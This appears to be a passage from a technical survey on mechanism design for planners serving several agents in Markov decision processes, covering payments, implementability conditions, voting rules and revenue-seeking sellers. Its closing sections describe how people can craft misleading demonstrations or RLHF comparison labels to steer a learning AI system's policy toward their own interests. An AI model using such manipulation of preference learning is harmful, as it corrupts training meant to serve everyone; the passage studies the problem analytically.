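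| Reports | Project | Payments in equal shares | Payments with a floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| −6, −6, −6 | No | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |
| −6, −6, 10 | No | −1, −1, 2 | −3, −3, 6 |
| −6, 10, 10 | Yes | −2, 1, 1 | 2, −1, −1 |
| 10, 10, 10 | Yes | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

With the floor, an honest agent gets 3 on average over its own two possible values, whatever the others report. With equal shares, that average is 5 if the others report one of each value and 1 if they report the same value. Suppose two agents with values −6 and 10 both report 10 while the third honestly reports −6. With equal shares, the two agents' combined return rises from 1 to 6, and the one who gains can compensate the other. With the floor, their combined return falls from 3 to 2.

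Csóka cites a setting in which deleting weakly dominated strategies removes every efficient outcome under the dynamic pivot mechanism too. Pivot payments can also support bad equilibria in a single auction. Suppose one bidder values an item at 0 or 2 and another at 1 or 3. If the first always bids 0 and the second always bids 3, neither can gain by changing, but the second wins even when she values the item at 1 and the first values it at 2. With guaranteed returns, no equilibrium can lose welfare this way, because each agent can secure their guarantee by being honest and the guarantees add up to the maximum welfare. *A 1.283 Price-of-Anarchy Bound for the Repeated Virtual First-Price Auction* (2026) cites the general result that each agent's return is then the same in every Nash equilibrium.

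Many payment rules provide such floors, but some leave agents with more risk than others. In *Risk-minimizing GUE-implementations of truthful reporting in a Dynamic Social Choice Problem*, Csóka and Viczián (2026) look for the least risky. In their example, agents decide who gets a calf that each values at a random amount between 0 and 1. Csóka and Viczián measure risk as the sum of the variances of the agents' final returns, or of their payments.

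| Three agents and a calf | Variance of returns | Variance of payments |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced mechanism | 0.145 | 0.161 |
| Floors, steadiest payments | 0.122 | 0.174 |
| Floors, steadiest returns | 0.032 | 0.265 |

The mechanism with the steadiest returns has the most volatile payments, because the payments have to offset the luck of who gets the calf. The balanced mechanism has the steadiest payments of the three, but it doesn't provide the floors. Csóka and Viczián also show that if a public event, such as a change in the weather, favours one agent, the planner can reduce the risk further by having the agents share its effect equally.

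Their results assume private values, independent types and simultaneous reports within each period. The planner must also know the agents' initial types, since it calculates the floors from them. Csóka's 2021 paper had already identified this as its one remaining weakness. In *Prior-free Collusion-proof Dynamic Mechanisms* (2025), Csóka lets agents report their initial types instead, which lowers the floors by an amount that depends on which initial types are possible.

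## Which policies can payments make truthful, and which can they not?

All the payments in the last section are for a planner who wants to maximise social welfare. A planner may have other aims, such as treating the agents equally, favouring one of them or earning money. Payments can keep the agents honest for only some of these aims. A policy rule, meaning a function from the agents' reports to a policy, is *implementable* if some payments make honest reporting optimal. We begin with the easiest case, in which agents report once.

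### A menu with prices

When everyone else's reports are fixed, Ana can get any policy that some report of hers would produce. Under a strategyproof mechanism, each of these policies has a single price, because if two reports led to the same policy at different prices, she would always send the cheaper one. The planner in effect offers Ana a menu of priced policies that depends only on the others' reports. Her own report picks an item, and reporting truthfully is best for her if the planner always gives her the item she would choose herself. In the pivot mechanism, when Ben reports 5 for R, Ana's menu is R for nothing and L for 5.

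Let r be Ana's reward function and d a policy's occupancy measure, both written as lists with one entry for each action in each state. Her return r·d is the sum of the products of matching entries. If the policy costs p, her payoff is r·d − p, which for a fixed item is a linear function of her rewards. Her best payoff,

U(r) = max (r·d − p) over all items on the menu,

is the highest of many linear functions, so it is convex. On the pivot menu, if L is worth v to Ana, U is 0 until v reaches 5 and v − 5 from there on.

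If Ana's rewards change from r to r′, she can still choose the item she had before. Writing d(r) for that item's occupancy measure, this means that

U(r′) ≥ U(r) + (r′ − r)·d(r).

The occupancy measure is therefore the slope of U at r. Conversely, if a rule's occupancy measures are the slopes of some convex function U, the planner can charge Ana r·d(r) − U(r). By the inequality, she then can't gain by claiming r when her rewards are r′. The mathematics goes back to R. Tyrrell Rockafellar's work on convex functions, as Rochet (2024) explains in *Multidimensional Screening After 37 years*.

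### Comparing types in pairs and in circles

A quicker test compares two types at a time. Suppose type r gets the policy d at price p, and type r′ gets d′ at price p′. Neither wants to imitate the other if

r′·(d − d′) ≤ p − p′ ≤ r·(d − d′).

A suitable price difference exists only if (r − r′)·(d − d′) ≥ 0, a condition called *monotonicity*. If Ana raises her reward for one action in one state and changes nothing else, the planner must take that action there at least as often as before.

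When a single number describes the agent's type and a higher number always makes more of the good worth more, monotonicity is also sufficient. With several numbers it isn't, as Jean-Charles Rochet showed in *A necessary and sufficient condition for rationalizability in a quasilinear context* (1987). Suppose Ana has one of three types, and the planner always gives her the site she likes second best:

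| Ana's type | Value of x | Value of y | Value of z | Site she gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 3 | 0 | x |
| 2 | 0 | 2 | 3 | y |
| 3 | 3 | 0 | 2 | z |

Every pair of types passes the test. To separate types 1 and 2, for example, y must cost between 1 and 2 more than x. But z must also cost at least 1 more than y, and x at least 1 more than z, so x would have to cost at least 3 more than itself.

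Rochet's condition, *cyclic monotonicity*, rules out such circles of any length. For any list of types that starts and ends with the same type, each step from a type *s* to the next type *t* contributes what *s*'s policy is worth to *t* minus what it is worth to *s*. These differences must sum to at most zero. In the example, each step from type 1 to 3 to 2 and back to 1 contributes 3 − 2 = 1, so the total is 3, which violates the condition.

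The condition is necessary because, by the inequality above, each amount is at most the rise in U from one type to the next, and the rises around any circle sum to zero. For sufficiency, we can fix a starting type and define U(r) as the largest total of the amounts along any chain of types from there to r. This total is finite because the amounts around any circle sum to at most zero, and U then determines the prices.

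Checking every circle is laborious. According to Rochet's survey, Michael Saks and Lan Yu showed that checking pairs is enough if the planner chooses among finitely many outcomes and every mixture of two possible types is also possible. Any extension of the second-choice rule to the types between Ana's three would therefore fail for some pair. The result doesn't cover planners who can randomise or split time in any proportion. All of this assumes that a payment of 1 always costs an agent exactly 1. *(Strong) Implementability with Transfer* (Tian and Hu, 2024) extends cyclic monotonicity to agents for whom that isn't true.

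### Sharing a machine

A policy that equalises returns for fairness fails the pair test. Ana and Ben share one machine, and having it all the time is worth a to Ana and b to Ben. If Ana has it for a share s of the time, their returns are sa and (1 − s)b. These are equal when s = b/(a + b), so Ana's share falls as a rises.

Suppose Ben's value is 1, and the policy gives Ana half the time if she reports a value of 1 and a quarter if she reports 3. If her value is 3, the larger share is worth 3 × 0.25 = 0.75 more to her, so it must cost at least 0.75 more to keep her from claiming 1. If her value is 1, the larger share is worth only 0.25 more to her, so it must cost at most 0.25 more to keep her from claiming 3. No payments satisfy both conditions. For example, if the planner paid Ana 0.75 to accept the smaller share, she would claim 3 when her value was 1.

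Maximising the lower of the two returns leads to the same shares, so this common idea of fairness fails too. Other aims pass:

| The planner's rule | Ana's share at value 1 | Ana's share at value 3 | Implementable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest sum of returns | any (a tie) | 1 | Yes |
| Largest product of returns | 1/2 | 1/2 | Yes |
| Shares proportional to values | 1/2 | 3/4 | Yes |
| Equal returns | 1/2 | 1/4 | No |

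For the proportional rule, the planner can work out the prices from the slope of U. Ana's payoff rises at a rate equal to her share, so her payoff at value a is the area under her shares from 0 to a. She therefore pays about 0.19 at value 1 and 0.64 at value 3. The difference is between the 0.25 that the extra quarter share is worth to her at value 1 and the 0.75 it is worth at value 3.

A policy that maximizes Nash welfare, the product of the agents' returns, can be made truthful with one machine only because each agent's share is the same whatever they report. With two machines, X and Y, this can be impossible. Suppose Ben values X at 1 and Y at 3. If Ana values X at 3 and Y at 1, the product is largest when she gets all of X and none of Y. If she values X at 0.2 and Y at 0.4, it is largest when she gets all of X and a quarter of Y. That quarter is worth 0.25 to her in the first case and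 0.1 in the second. Its price would have to be at least 0.25 to stop her from claiming the second values in the first case, and at most 0.1 to stop her from claiming the first values in the second, so no payment makes her truthful in both.

But the product ignores scale, so halving all of Ana's rewards never changes the policy and can't change the price either. If one item on her menu cost more than another, then with small enough rewards she would refuse the more expensive one even where the rule assigns it to her. Every item must therefore cost the same, which means payments can't affect her choice. The same argument applies to the rescaling remedy from the first section, which gave each agent's worst policy a 0 and best policy a 1. Ana could manipulate that rule without payments, so she can also manipulate it with them, provided that her rewards can be arbitrarily small.

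### Weights and boosts

Maximising a sum is more flexible than it looks. An *affine maximiser* gives each agent i a weight wᵢ of at least zero and each policy π a boost B(π), neither of which depends on the reports, and picks the policy that maximises

w₁V₁(π) + … + wₙVₙ(π) + B(π),

where Vᵢ is agent i's reported return. In the version that Curry and colleagues define for MDPs, the planner attaches boosts to actions in states, so it can still add everything into one reward function and solve an ordinary MDP.

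An agent with a positive weight pays the pivot payment calculated from the weighted sum, divided by the agent's own weight. Multiplying the agent's payoff by its weight reduces the proof of truthfulness to the one for the ordinary pivot mechanism. If Ana's weight is 3 and Ben's is 1, the planner compares 3 × 2 = 6 for L with 5 for R, opens at L and charges Ana 5/3. If instead both weights are 1 but opening at R costs the planner 4, a boost of −4 lowers R's total from 5 to 1, so Ana gets L and pays 1.

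In 1979 Kevin Roberts proved that, under certain conditions, affine maximisers are the only rules that payments can make truthful. *Roberts' Theorem with Neutrality* (Mishra and Sen, 2010) states the result for rules that don't use chance. There must be finitely many alternatives, but at least three, and the rule must pick each of them for some reports. Each agent may assign any number to each alternative. Under similar conditions but without payments, the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem leaves only dictatorships, which are affine maximisers with all the weight on one agent. Payments thus allow the planner to spread the weight across agents and add boosts.

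The first step of the proof uses monotonicity to show that if the planner picks a, and every agent's value for a then rises by more than its value for any other alternative, the planner still picks a. Suppose the agents change their reports one at a time. If one agent's change moved the choice from a to b, monotonicity would require that agent's value for b to have risen at least as much as its value for a, which is false. For rules that treat all alternatives alike, Mishra and Sen show that the planner must then rank alternatives by the list of agents' values for each one, and that only a weighted sum can produce such a ranking.

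An affine maximiser that gives some agents zero weight is implementable only if the rule that breaks ties left by the weighted agents is implementable for the zero-weight agents. *Truthful Implementation and Preference Aggregation in Restricted Domains* (Carbajal, McLennan and Tourky, 2012) corrects Roberts' original claim that affine maximisers are always implementable. For example, if all the weight is on Ana, and the planner picks the option Ben likes least whenever Ana has several favourites, then Ben has a reason to lie about his preferences.

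### Where Roberts' theorem stops

A one-state, one-step MDP can meet the theorem's conditions, since its actions are just alternatives. Curry and colleagues cite such cases as one reason to search only among affine maximisers. In other MDPs, that restriction may exclude good truthful rules.

Ana and Ben's choice between L and R falls outside the theorem because it has only two alternatives. Carbajal and colleagues show that with two alternatives, a rule is implementable exactly when each agent faces a cutoff, set by the others' reports, above which the agent gets the alternative it prefers. For example, the planner could open at L whenever the square of Ana's value exceeds Ben's value, a rule that no weights and boosts can reproduce. If Ana's value is 2 and Ben's is 5, the planner opens at R, since 4 is less than 5, and Ben pays 4. Ana would win if her value were above √5, about 2.24, and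 she would pay √5.

The theorem also requires that an agent can value one alternative more without valuing any other more. In an MDP, a higher reward for one action raises the return of every policy that takes it. Mishra, Nath and Roy (2017), in *Separability and decomposition in mechanism design with transfers*, study the case where the planner chooses separately in each period from at least three options, and agents add up their values across periods. They also require *unanimity*, which means that the planner adopts any plan that all agents like best. Every implementable rule then maximises a weighted sum of the agents' values in each period, but the weights can differ between periods. Ana's reports might count double in the first period and Ben's in the second, which no single set of weights can reproduce.

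Without unanimity, boosts can make the choice in one period depend on values in another, even when nothing else links the two periods. In an example from Mishra and colleagues, the planner adds 0.95 to the plan of choosing a in both periods and 1 to the plan of choosing b in both. All values start near zero, so the planner chooses b twice. If one agent's value for a in the second period rises to 0.1, the planner chooses a in both periods, although nobody's first-period values have changed.

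Exceptions also arise when agents' values are bounded. Mishra and Sen describe a rule for two agents whose values for a, b and c lie between 0 and 1. The planner adds up the two values for each alternative, subtracts 1.5 from the total for a, and picks the alternative with the highest result. But if the first agent prefers c to b by at least 0.5 and the second prefers b to c by at least 0.5, the planner picks c whatever the totals. Suitable payments make this rule truthful, although it isn't an affine maximiser. Mishra and Sen prove that with bounded values such exceptions disappear if the planner must treat all alternatives alike, which this rule doesn't.

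A planner who can split time or randomise has infinitely many alternatives. Carbajal and colleagues extend Roberts' theorem to infinite sets if agents can have any continuous values over them. Returns are more restricted because they are linear in the occupancy measure. This restriction allows some policies that are not affine maximisers to be implementable, such as sharing the machine in proportion to value. The proportional share depends on the ratio of a to b, whereas an affine maximiser's choice depends on their weighted difference.

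### When types change

With repeated reports, the policy still determines the slope of an agent's payoff, but the slope now involves later periods. Suppose an agent with type θ in some period earns θx from getting an amount x of the machine. A higher type today may also mean higher types later. To isolate this effect, Pavan and colleagues write each later type as a function of today's type and of random shocks that today's type doesn't influence. The *impulse response* I(s, t) is the change in the type in period t per unit change in the type in period s, with the shocks held fixed. If each period's type is a share g of the previous type plus a fresh shock, I(s, t) is g^(t − s), which is always 1 when g = 1.

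Their *envelope formula* gives the slope of an honest agent's expected payoff V in its current type:

V′(θₛ) = E[xₛ + γ I(s, s+1) xₛ₊₁ + γ² I(s, s+2) xₛ₊₂ + …].

If g is 0.5, there is no discounting, and the agent gets the whole machine for three periods, then the slope is 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 = 1.75.

The formula comes from considering an agent that slightly misreports its type today and then reports the shocks honestly. Because honesty is the best choice, this small lie has no first-order effect on its payoff. So when its true type changes slightly, its payoff changes only through the direct effect on its rewards, with all its reports held fixed. Payments don't appear in the formula, so once the planner sets the lowest initial type's payoff, the policy rule determines the expected payoff of every other initial type, and therefore the average payments. The formula assumes that types are independent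 and change smoothly.

The formula covers only small lies. For larger ones, let D(r; q) be the right-hand side for an agent whose type is r, if it reports q now and is honest afterwards. An agent with type θ that claims q gets the payoff of an honest type q plus the area under D(r; q) from q to θ. If it is honest, it gets the same payoff plus the area under D(r; r). Honesty is therefore best if

∫ [D(r; r) − D(r; q)] dr ≥ 0, from q to θ.

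Pavan and colleagues call this condition *integral monotonicity*. They prove that in Markov settings, where an agent who lied earlier can go back to reporting truthfully, a rule is Bayesian implementable if and only if the condition holds for every agent, history, θ and q.

For a single decision about the machine, D is just the share, and the condition reduces to shares that rise with the report. With several periods, one report can give an agent more now and less later, and whether that is acceptable depends on how long its type lasts. Suppose the planner gives the following amounts of the machine, depending only on the first report:

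| First report | Use in period 1 | Use in period 2 | D if g = 0.5 | D if g = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1/2 | 0.25 | 1 | 0.75 | 1.25 |
| Above 1/2 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.875 | 1 |

Payments can make the rule truthful if g is 0.5, because high types then care mostly about the first period. No payments can make it truthful if g is 1, because high types then value the second period as much as the first, and the total falls as the report rises.

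No simpler condition holds for exactly the implementable rules, so planners usually check a stricter one. The strictest requires that a higher report give the agent more in every period. A looser one requires only that D rise with the report, so gains in some periods can offset losses in others. Pavan and colleagues use the looser condition for auctions of goods whose value buyers learn only by trying them.

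### What a revenue-seeking planner gives up

These conditions also show how far a revenue-maximizing planner will depart from the welfare-maximizing policy. Suppose a seller can supply one item per period at no cost. The buyer's first type is uniform between 0 and 1, and each later type is g times the previous one plus a shock. By the envelope formula, supplying an item t periods after the first to a buyer whose first type was θ₀ raises the payoff of every higher first type by gᵗ, ignoring discounting. A fraction 1 − θ₀ of buyers have higher first types. In a one-time sale, t = 0, so the seller treats a value of θ₀ as θ₀ − (1 − θ₀), which is positive only when θ₀ is above one half.

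For later periods, the seller behaves as if the buyer's value were

θₜ − gᵗ(1 − θ₀).

With g equal to 0.5, the reductions are:

| First type | First period | One period later | Two periods later | Three periods later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.05 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A buyer whose first type was 0.2 doesn't get the item two periods later if she then values it at 0.15, even though it costs nothing to supply. The seller accepts that loss because it makes a low first report less attractive to buyers with high first types, who then pay more at the start. The reduction depends on the first report but not on anything the buyer learns later, which fits Eső and Szentes's finding about information that agents acquire after signing.

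In an earlier version of their paper (2008), Pavan, Segal and Toikka call this reduction a *handicap*. An agent in effect pays at the start to lower its later handicaps. After the first reports, the planner can run a welfare-maximising mechanism on the reduced values, which amounts to an affine maximiser with boosts set by the first reports.

The handicap follows the impulse response, so it need not fade over time. If a type reacts more than one-for-one to the previous type over some range, the handicap grows there. The handicap can also be negative. Suppose a higher first type only makes the later value more uncertain. When the later value turns out low, a higher first type would have made it even lower, so the handicap is negative and the seller supplies more than would be best for welfare. Pascal Courty and Hao Li found this for tickets sold in advance.

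### Auctions that remember the first bid

In the *bandit auctions* that Pavan and colleagues study, a seller allocates one item per period, and a bidder's value changes only when she wins and tries the item. Each win adds a random amount that doesn't depend on her current value, so the impulse response is always 1 and the handicap never shrinks. The revenue-maximizing policy gives the item to the bidder with the highest Gittins index, calculated after subtracting her handicap, if that index is positive.

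When first values are uniform between 0 and 1, a bidder who began at 0.6 has a permanent handicap of 0.4, and one who began at 0.9 has a handicap of 0.1. Suppose they now value the item at 0.9 and 0.7, and neither has anything left to learn. Subtracting the handicaps leaves 0.5 and 0.6, so the second bidder keeps winning although the first values the item more. An ordinary auction with a minimum price each period would not have this effect.

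The rule doesn't satisfy the strictest monotonicity condition, because a higher bid may win a bidder the item today, and a bad experience with it may then make her lose in several later periods. But on average a higher bid shortens the wait for every later win, and Pavan and colleagues prove that this is enough to make the rule truthful if first values come from a distribution like the uniform one.

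Kakade, Lobel and Nazerzadeh (2011), in *Optimal Dynamic Mechanism Design and the Virtual Pivot Mechanism*, cover a wider class. They require that an agent's first signal combine with all later signals by multiplication or addition. For instance, a retailer knows its profit margin from the start and learns demand over time, and its value is the margin times demand. The planner charges a fee at the start and uses each agent's first report to set its weight in the multiplicative case or its boosts in the additive case. The planner then runs the dynamic pivot mechanism on the adjusted welfare. Agents report their whole history again each period, but later reports don't change the weights or boosts. The mechanism is periodic ex post truthful, and no Bayesian truthful mechanism that agents are willing to join earns more.

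With one retailer, the mechanism becomes a simple contract. If the retailer's margin s is uniform between 0 and 1, its weight is 2 − 1/s, and the planner turns it away if its margin is below one half. A retailer with a higher margin pays a fee and can then buy each unit at the production cost divided by its weight. If a unit costs 0.3 to produce, a retailer with a margin of 0.8 has a weight of 0.75 and pays 0.4 per unit, while one with a margin of 0.6 pays 0.9. The price stays constant even if the planner knows that demand will grow.

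### When the revenue formula gives an impossible policy

The formula for reduced values accounts only for small lies in the first report, so the planner has to check afterwards that the resulting policy is implementable, and sometimes it isn't. Pavan and colleagues cite work by Marco Battaglini and Rohit Lamba on types that usually stay the same but occasionally change completely. Suppose the first type is uniform between 0 and 1, and the second equals the first with some probability and is otherwise a fresh draw. The impulse response is 1 if the type hasn't changed and 0 if it has.

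A buyer whose type stays at 0.4 therefore has a reduced value of 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2 and gets nothing. A buyer whose type has moved from 0.4 to 0.39 has no reduction, so they get the item. This allocation violates monotonicity, and no payments can stop the first buyer from claiming 0.39.

Kakade and colleagues give a case where the policy looks monotone but still fails. A buyer's first type s is uniform between 0 and 1. She then hears one of two equally likely pieces of news. After the first, the item is worth s plus a constant, say s + 2, and after the second it is worth a multiple of s, say 10s. Under the formula, the seller always sells after the first, and sells after the second only if s is at least 0.5.

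By the envelope formula, an honest buyer with s = 0.5 must end up only 0.25 better off than one with s = 0, because buyers with s below 0.5 get the item only after the first piece of news. But she could claim s = 0 and then report each piece of news as the other. She would get the item half the time, when it is worth 5 to her, for an average value of 2.5. A buyer with s = 0 gets it half the time, when it is worth 2, for an average value of 1. Both pay the same on average, so the lie leaves her 1.5 better off than the buyer with s = 0. That is more than 0.25, so no payments can make the policy truthful, and the planner must settle for a different policy and less revenue.

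Both approaches also assume that each agent's first piece of news is a single number. In an MDP it may be a reward function, and then no general formula for the best policy is known, even for a one-time sale. Rochet's survey describes a seller with two goods whose values to the buyer are independent and uniform between c and c + 1. When c is between 0 and 0.77, the best menu includes an item that gives the buyer one good for certain and the other with some probability. Sergiu Hart and Philip Reny found that with several goods, raising the buyer's values can lower the seller's maximum revenue.

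## What can a planner do without payments?

Without payments, the items on an agent's menu have no prices, but a rule is still strategyproof exactly when each agent gets its favourite item from its menu. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) traces this condition to Salvador Barberà and Bezalel Peleg. The planner can no longer deter Ana from choosing L by charging her 5 for it, and can only take L off her menu. All the agents share one policy, so that policy has to be the favourite item on every agent's menu. How hard this is depends on how many different rankings of policies the agents' rewards can express.

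### When rewards can express any ranking

Suppose the planner chooses a or b in each of two periods, nothing happens by chance, and the second-period state records the first choice. The possible trajectories are aa, ab, ba and bb. Ana's second-period reward can depend on both choices, so her total reward for each trajectory can be any number, and all 24 strict rankings are possible. With any number of periods, every ranking is still possible if each history leads to its own state, because an agent's reward for the last action can then depend on the history in any way.

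The trajectories are then like candidates in an election, so the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem applies. A strategyproof rule that doesn't use chance and can reach at least three trajectories always picks the same agent's favourite among those trajectories.

Asking for numbers instead of rankings doesn't help, since Gibbard's version of the theorem covers numerical reports too.

When transitions involve chance, the planner chooses among policies, and an agent's value for a policy is an average over trajectories. This rules out some rankings of the policies, so the theorem doesn't apply directly.

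### Decisions that do not affect each other

Now suppose the planner's first choice does not affect the second-period state. Ana's return is then a reward for the first choice plus a reward for the second, so only 8 of the 24 rankings remain possible. For example, if she prefers a in both periods, she must rank aa first and bb last.

A majority vote in each period is strategyproof if each period has two options and the choice doesn't affect later periods. An odd number of agents report their reward functions before the first action, and in each period the planner takes the option that more of the reports favour. An agent's lie can change a period's outcome only from the option she prefers to the other one, so she can't gain in any period by lying, whatever the others report. Her return is the sum of her rewards over the periods, so she can't gain overall either.

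The agents have to report everything at once. If they vote period by period and see the results, Ben can plan to vote against Ana in the second period if she votes for a in the first. The mechanism is then only ex post truthful, as in the two auctions held in a row.

Majority voting also ignores how strongly agents feel, and over several periods this can hurt everyone. In the following example, an agent gets the number shown if the planner picks the option next to it, and nothing otherwise:

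| Agent | Period 1 | Period 2 | Period 3 | Return if majorities decide (aaa) | Return from bbb |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | b: 5 | a: 1 | a: 1 | 2 | 5 |
| Ben | a: 1 | b: 5 | a: 1 | 2 | 5 |
| Cleo | a: 1 | a: 1 | b: 5 | 2 | 5 |

All three agents would be better off if the planner did the opposite of what the majority wants in every period.

The planner can't fix this by considering several periods together. *Decomposability and Strategy-proofness in Multidimensional Models* (2023) cites a 1999 paper by Michel Le Breton and Arunava Sen. They showed that when preferences are strict, separable and varied enough, every strategyproof rule that can reach all plans splits into a separate strategyproof rule for each component, which here is a period. A period with two options can use majority vote or some other vote in which extra support never hurts an option. A period with three or more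 options must have a dictator, by the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, but different periods can have different dictators.

Even a simple link between the periods can make the majority vote manipulable. Suppose Ana gets 1 from a in the first period and 1 from b in the second, but loses 3 if the planner switches between them. If the others' votes will make b the second-period choice, she wants b in the first period too, since this gives her 1 instead of −1. If they will make it a, she wants a in both periods. So she has no first-period vote that is best whatever the others do.

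### Leaving the choice to chance

A planner can also draw an agent at random and follow that agent's favourite policy. This is *random dictatorship*, the counterpart of Gibbard's ballot from a hat. With n agents and no negative returns, it achieves on average at least 1/n of the best possible welfare, because each agent gets its own best return with probability at least 1/n, and the best possible welfare can't exceed the sum of those returns. For Ana and Ben's choice of site, the average welfare is 3.5, compared with a best possible welfare of 5.

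In an MDP, the planner has to draw the dictator once, at the start, to keep random dictatorship strategyproof. Suppose Ana can choose between an immediate reward of 1 and a project that gives her 1.5 if the planner works on it in both periods. If the planner draws a new dictator each period and Ben would never continue the project, starting it is worth only 0.75 to Ana, so she would do better to claim that the project is worthless to her and get the immediate reward.

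Instead of giving one agent complete control for the whole run, the planner can average the occupancy measures of the agents' favourite policies and follow a single randomised policy that has this average. Each agent's return is linear in the occupancy measure, so each expects the same return as when the planner draws one agent at random and follows that agent's favourite policy. This works only if the planner can choose the average. *Strategy-proof choice on strictly convex frontiers* (Chen and Wang, 2026) considers agents with linear values who choose a point on the surface of a rounded body, such as a sphere. If the rule must respect unanimous agreement and stay on the surface, only dictatorships are strategyproof. If it may also choose points inside the body, fixed weighted averages of the agents' favourite points are strategyproof too.

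Gibbard extended his theorem to lotteries in 1978, in *Straightforwardness of Game Forms with Lotteries as Outcomes*. He showed that if agents' preferences are unrestricted, a rule that gives everyone a dominant strategy must be a lottery over *duples*, which choose between two fixed alternatives, and *unilateral* rules, which let one agent pick from a fixed set of lotteries. In 1980 Aanund Hylland showed that when agents report numerical values for three or more alternatives, a strategyproof rule that adopts an alternative whenever everyone likes it best must be a random dictatorship.

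One way to relax these results is to rule out some reward functions. Lederer (2025), in *Strategyproof Randomized Social Choice for Restricted Sets of Utility Functions*, proposes that the planner adopt any option that more than half the agents like best, and otherwise choose with equal probability among the options that at least one agent likes best. Suppose Ana likes x best, two other agents favour y and two favour z. Ana values x at 1, z at 0 and y at some number u in between. If she is honest, she expects (1 + u)/3 from the draw. If she votes for y, it wins outright and she gets u, so she gains by lying only if u is above one half. Honesty is best for agents who like their first choice much more than their second. But Lederer shows that if agents may be nearly indifferent between their top two options, no strategyproof rule that avoids unanimously inferior options can be much more decisive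 than a random dictatorship.

These results bear on a conjecture by Alamdari and colleagues that something like the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem holds when agents rank the policies of an MDP. The general conjecture appears to be unsettled. Hylland's result covers MDPs with one state and three or more actions. To prove that some voting rules are hard to compute, Alamdari and colleagues use MDPs in which every action leads to every state with equal probability, so a choice in one state has no effect on the others. If each state in such an MDP has two actions, a majority vote in each state is strategyproof, has no dictator and can reach every deterministic policy. The impossibility therefore can't hold for every MDP, and the open question is which links between states cause it. Even for ordinary lotteries, a full description of the strategyproof rules for agents who maximise expected value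 is a long-standing open problem, according to Wojtowicz and colleagues.

Alamdari and colleagues expect manipulation to be difficult in practice if the planner infers rewards from agents' behavior, because an agent would have to act in a way that creates exactly the right false impression.

### Manipulating a system that learns from demonstrations

*Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Critch and colleagues, 2020) considers several people who each demonstrate a trajectory in an MDP to an AI system, which then computes a policy meant to serve them all. By Gibbard's 1978 theorem, if people's rewards are unrestricted, the system is manipulable unless it is a lottery over duples and unilateral rules. For one widely used method of learning from behaviour, a person can easily calculate which demonstration would mislead the system to their advantage.

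In *feature matching*, a system learns a policy whose average features equal the average features of the demonstrations. Features are measurable properties of a trajectory, such as the time spent in each place, and the system assumes that rewards are a weighted sum of them. Suppose Ana and Ben each demonstrate a ten-hour delivery round. Ana would like the system to spend 6 hours on her street, and Ben would like it to spend 2. If both demonstrate what they want, the system spends 4 hours there. Ana can instead demonstrate spending all 10 hours there, which raises the average to (10 + 2)/2 = 6, the amount she wanted. Ben's best response is to demonstrate spending none, and the system then spends 5 hours there.

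With N people, a manipulator who wants features f should demonstrate N × f minus the sum of the others' features. If no trajectory has those features, the manipulator looks for the occupancy measure that comes closest, which is a least-squares problem with linear constraints and can be solved in polynomial time. When Fickinger and colleagues tried this in a small grid world, the computation took very little time, and the best demonstration differed from the honest one. The calculation requires knowing the other demonstrations, and it exploits feature matching in particular. The voting rules that Alamdari and colleagues propose might be harder to manipulate.

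### When lying is costly

Demonstrations can also affect the people who give them. If Ana demonstrates by delivering parcels for ten hours, she bears the consequences of her route whatever the system learns from it. Fickinger and colleagues define an agent's payoff as β times its return from its own demonstration plus its return from the system's behaviour, so β measures how much the demonstration itself matters.

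Suppose rewards are whole numbers from 0 to M and trajectories have T steps. An agent loses at least β if it gives a demonstration that isn't the best one for itself, and the system's behaviour can't be worth more than T × M to it. If β is larger than T × M, the agent therefore gives a demonstration that is best for itself, whatever rule the system uses. Fickinger and colleagues put the threshold at M, which is enough when T = 1. The agent can still choose strategically between demonstrations that tie as its best.

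A smaller β also helps. Suppose three people each vote for one of three options. An option with at least two votes wins, and the planner picks one at random if all three votes differ. Each person's values for the options are at least 0 and add up to 1. If the other two vote for Ana's second and third choices, an honest vote leads to a random pick with an expected value of 1/3 to her, while a vote for her second choice makes it win. She gains by lying if she values her second choice at more than 1/3, as she does in one third of all possible value functions. Now suppose she also receives the value of whatever she votes for, with β = 1. An honest vote gives her the value of her first choice plus 1/3, and a lie gives her twice the value of her second. With values of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, she gets 0.83 by being honest and 0.8 by lying. She now gains by lying in only one ninth of value functions.

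In the grid world, however, the manipulator became honest only when β exceeded 100. A planner who relies on the losses from lying to keep people honest therefore needs them to care far more about the demonstrations than about what the system later does. That may be true of a worker whose own job is at stake, but not of someone who spends an hour training a system that will run for years.

Even honest demonstrations show only what each person likes best. If two people value three actions at (0.6, 0.4, 0) and (0, 0.4, 0.6), the middle action gives the highest welfare, 0.8, but neither will demonstrate it. Fickinger and colleagues propose having people pick actions in rounds, with each person rewarded for an action only the first time they pick it. People who prefer earlier rewards then pick actions in order of preference. An action earns 1/t points from each person who first picks it in round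 t. The system later adopts an action with probability proportional to its points, but sometimes it stops early and picks one at random. With M actions, the best possible welfare is at most a constant multiple of √(M log M) times the welfare this mechanism achieves.

### Comparisons between behaviours

Labelling data rarely has such consequences for the labeller. This is usually the case in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the training on pairwise comparisons that Kleine Buening and colleagues study. Their model also makes rewards a weighted sum of known features. In their simplest example, behaviour a has features (1/2, 1/2) and behaviour b has (3/4, 0). The first labeller cares only about the first feature and the second only about the second. The first can gain by pretending to dislike the second feature:

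| | Behaviour a | Behaviour b |
|---|---|---|
| First labeller's true value | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| Second labeller's true value | 0.5 | 0 |
| Total if both are honest | 1 | 0.75 |
| First labeller's claimed value | 0 | 0.75 |
| Total after the lie | 0.5 | 0.75 |

The system switches from a to b, and welfare falls from 1 to 0.75. Maximising the lowest return instead of the total does not prevent this. If the second labeller weights both features at 1/2, honest reports lead to a, where each labeller gets 0.5, and the same lie moves the choice to b.

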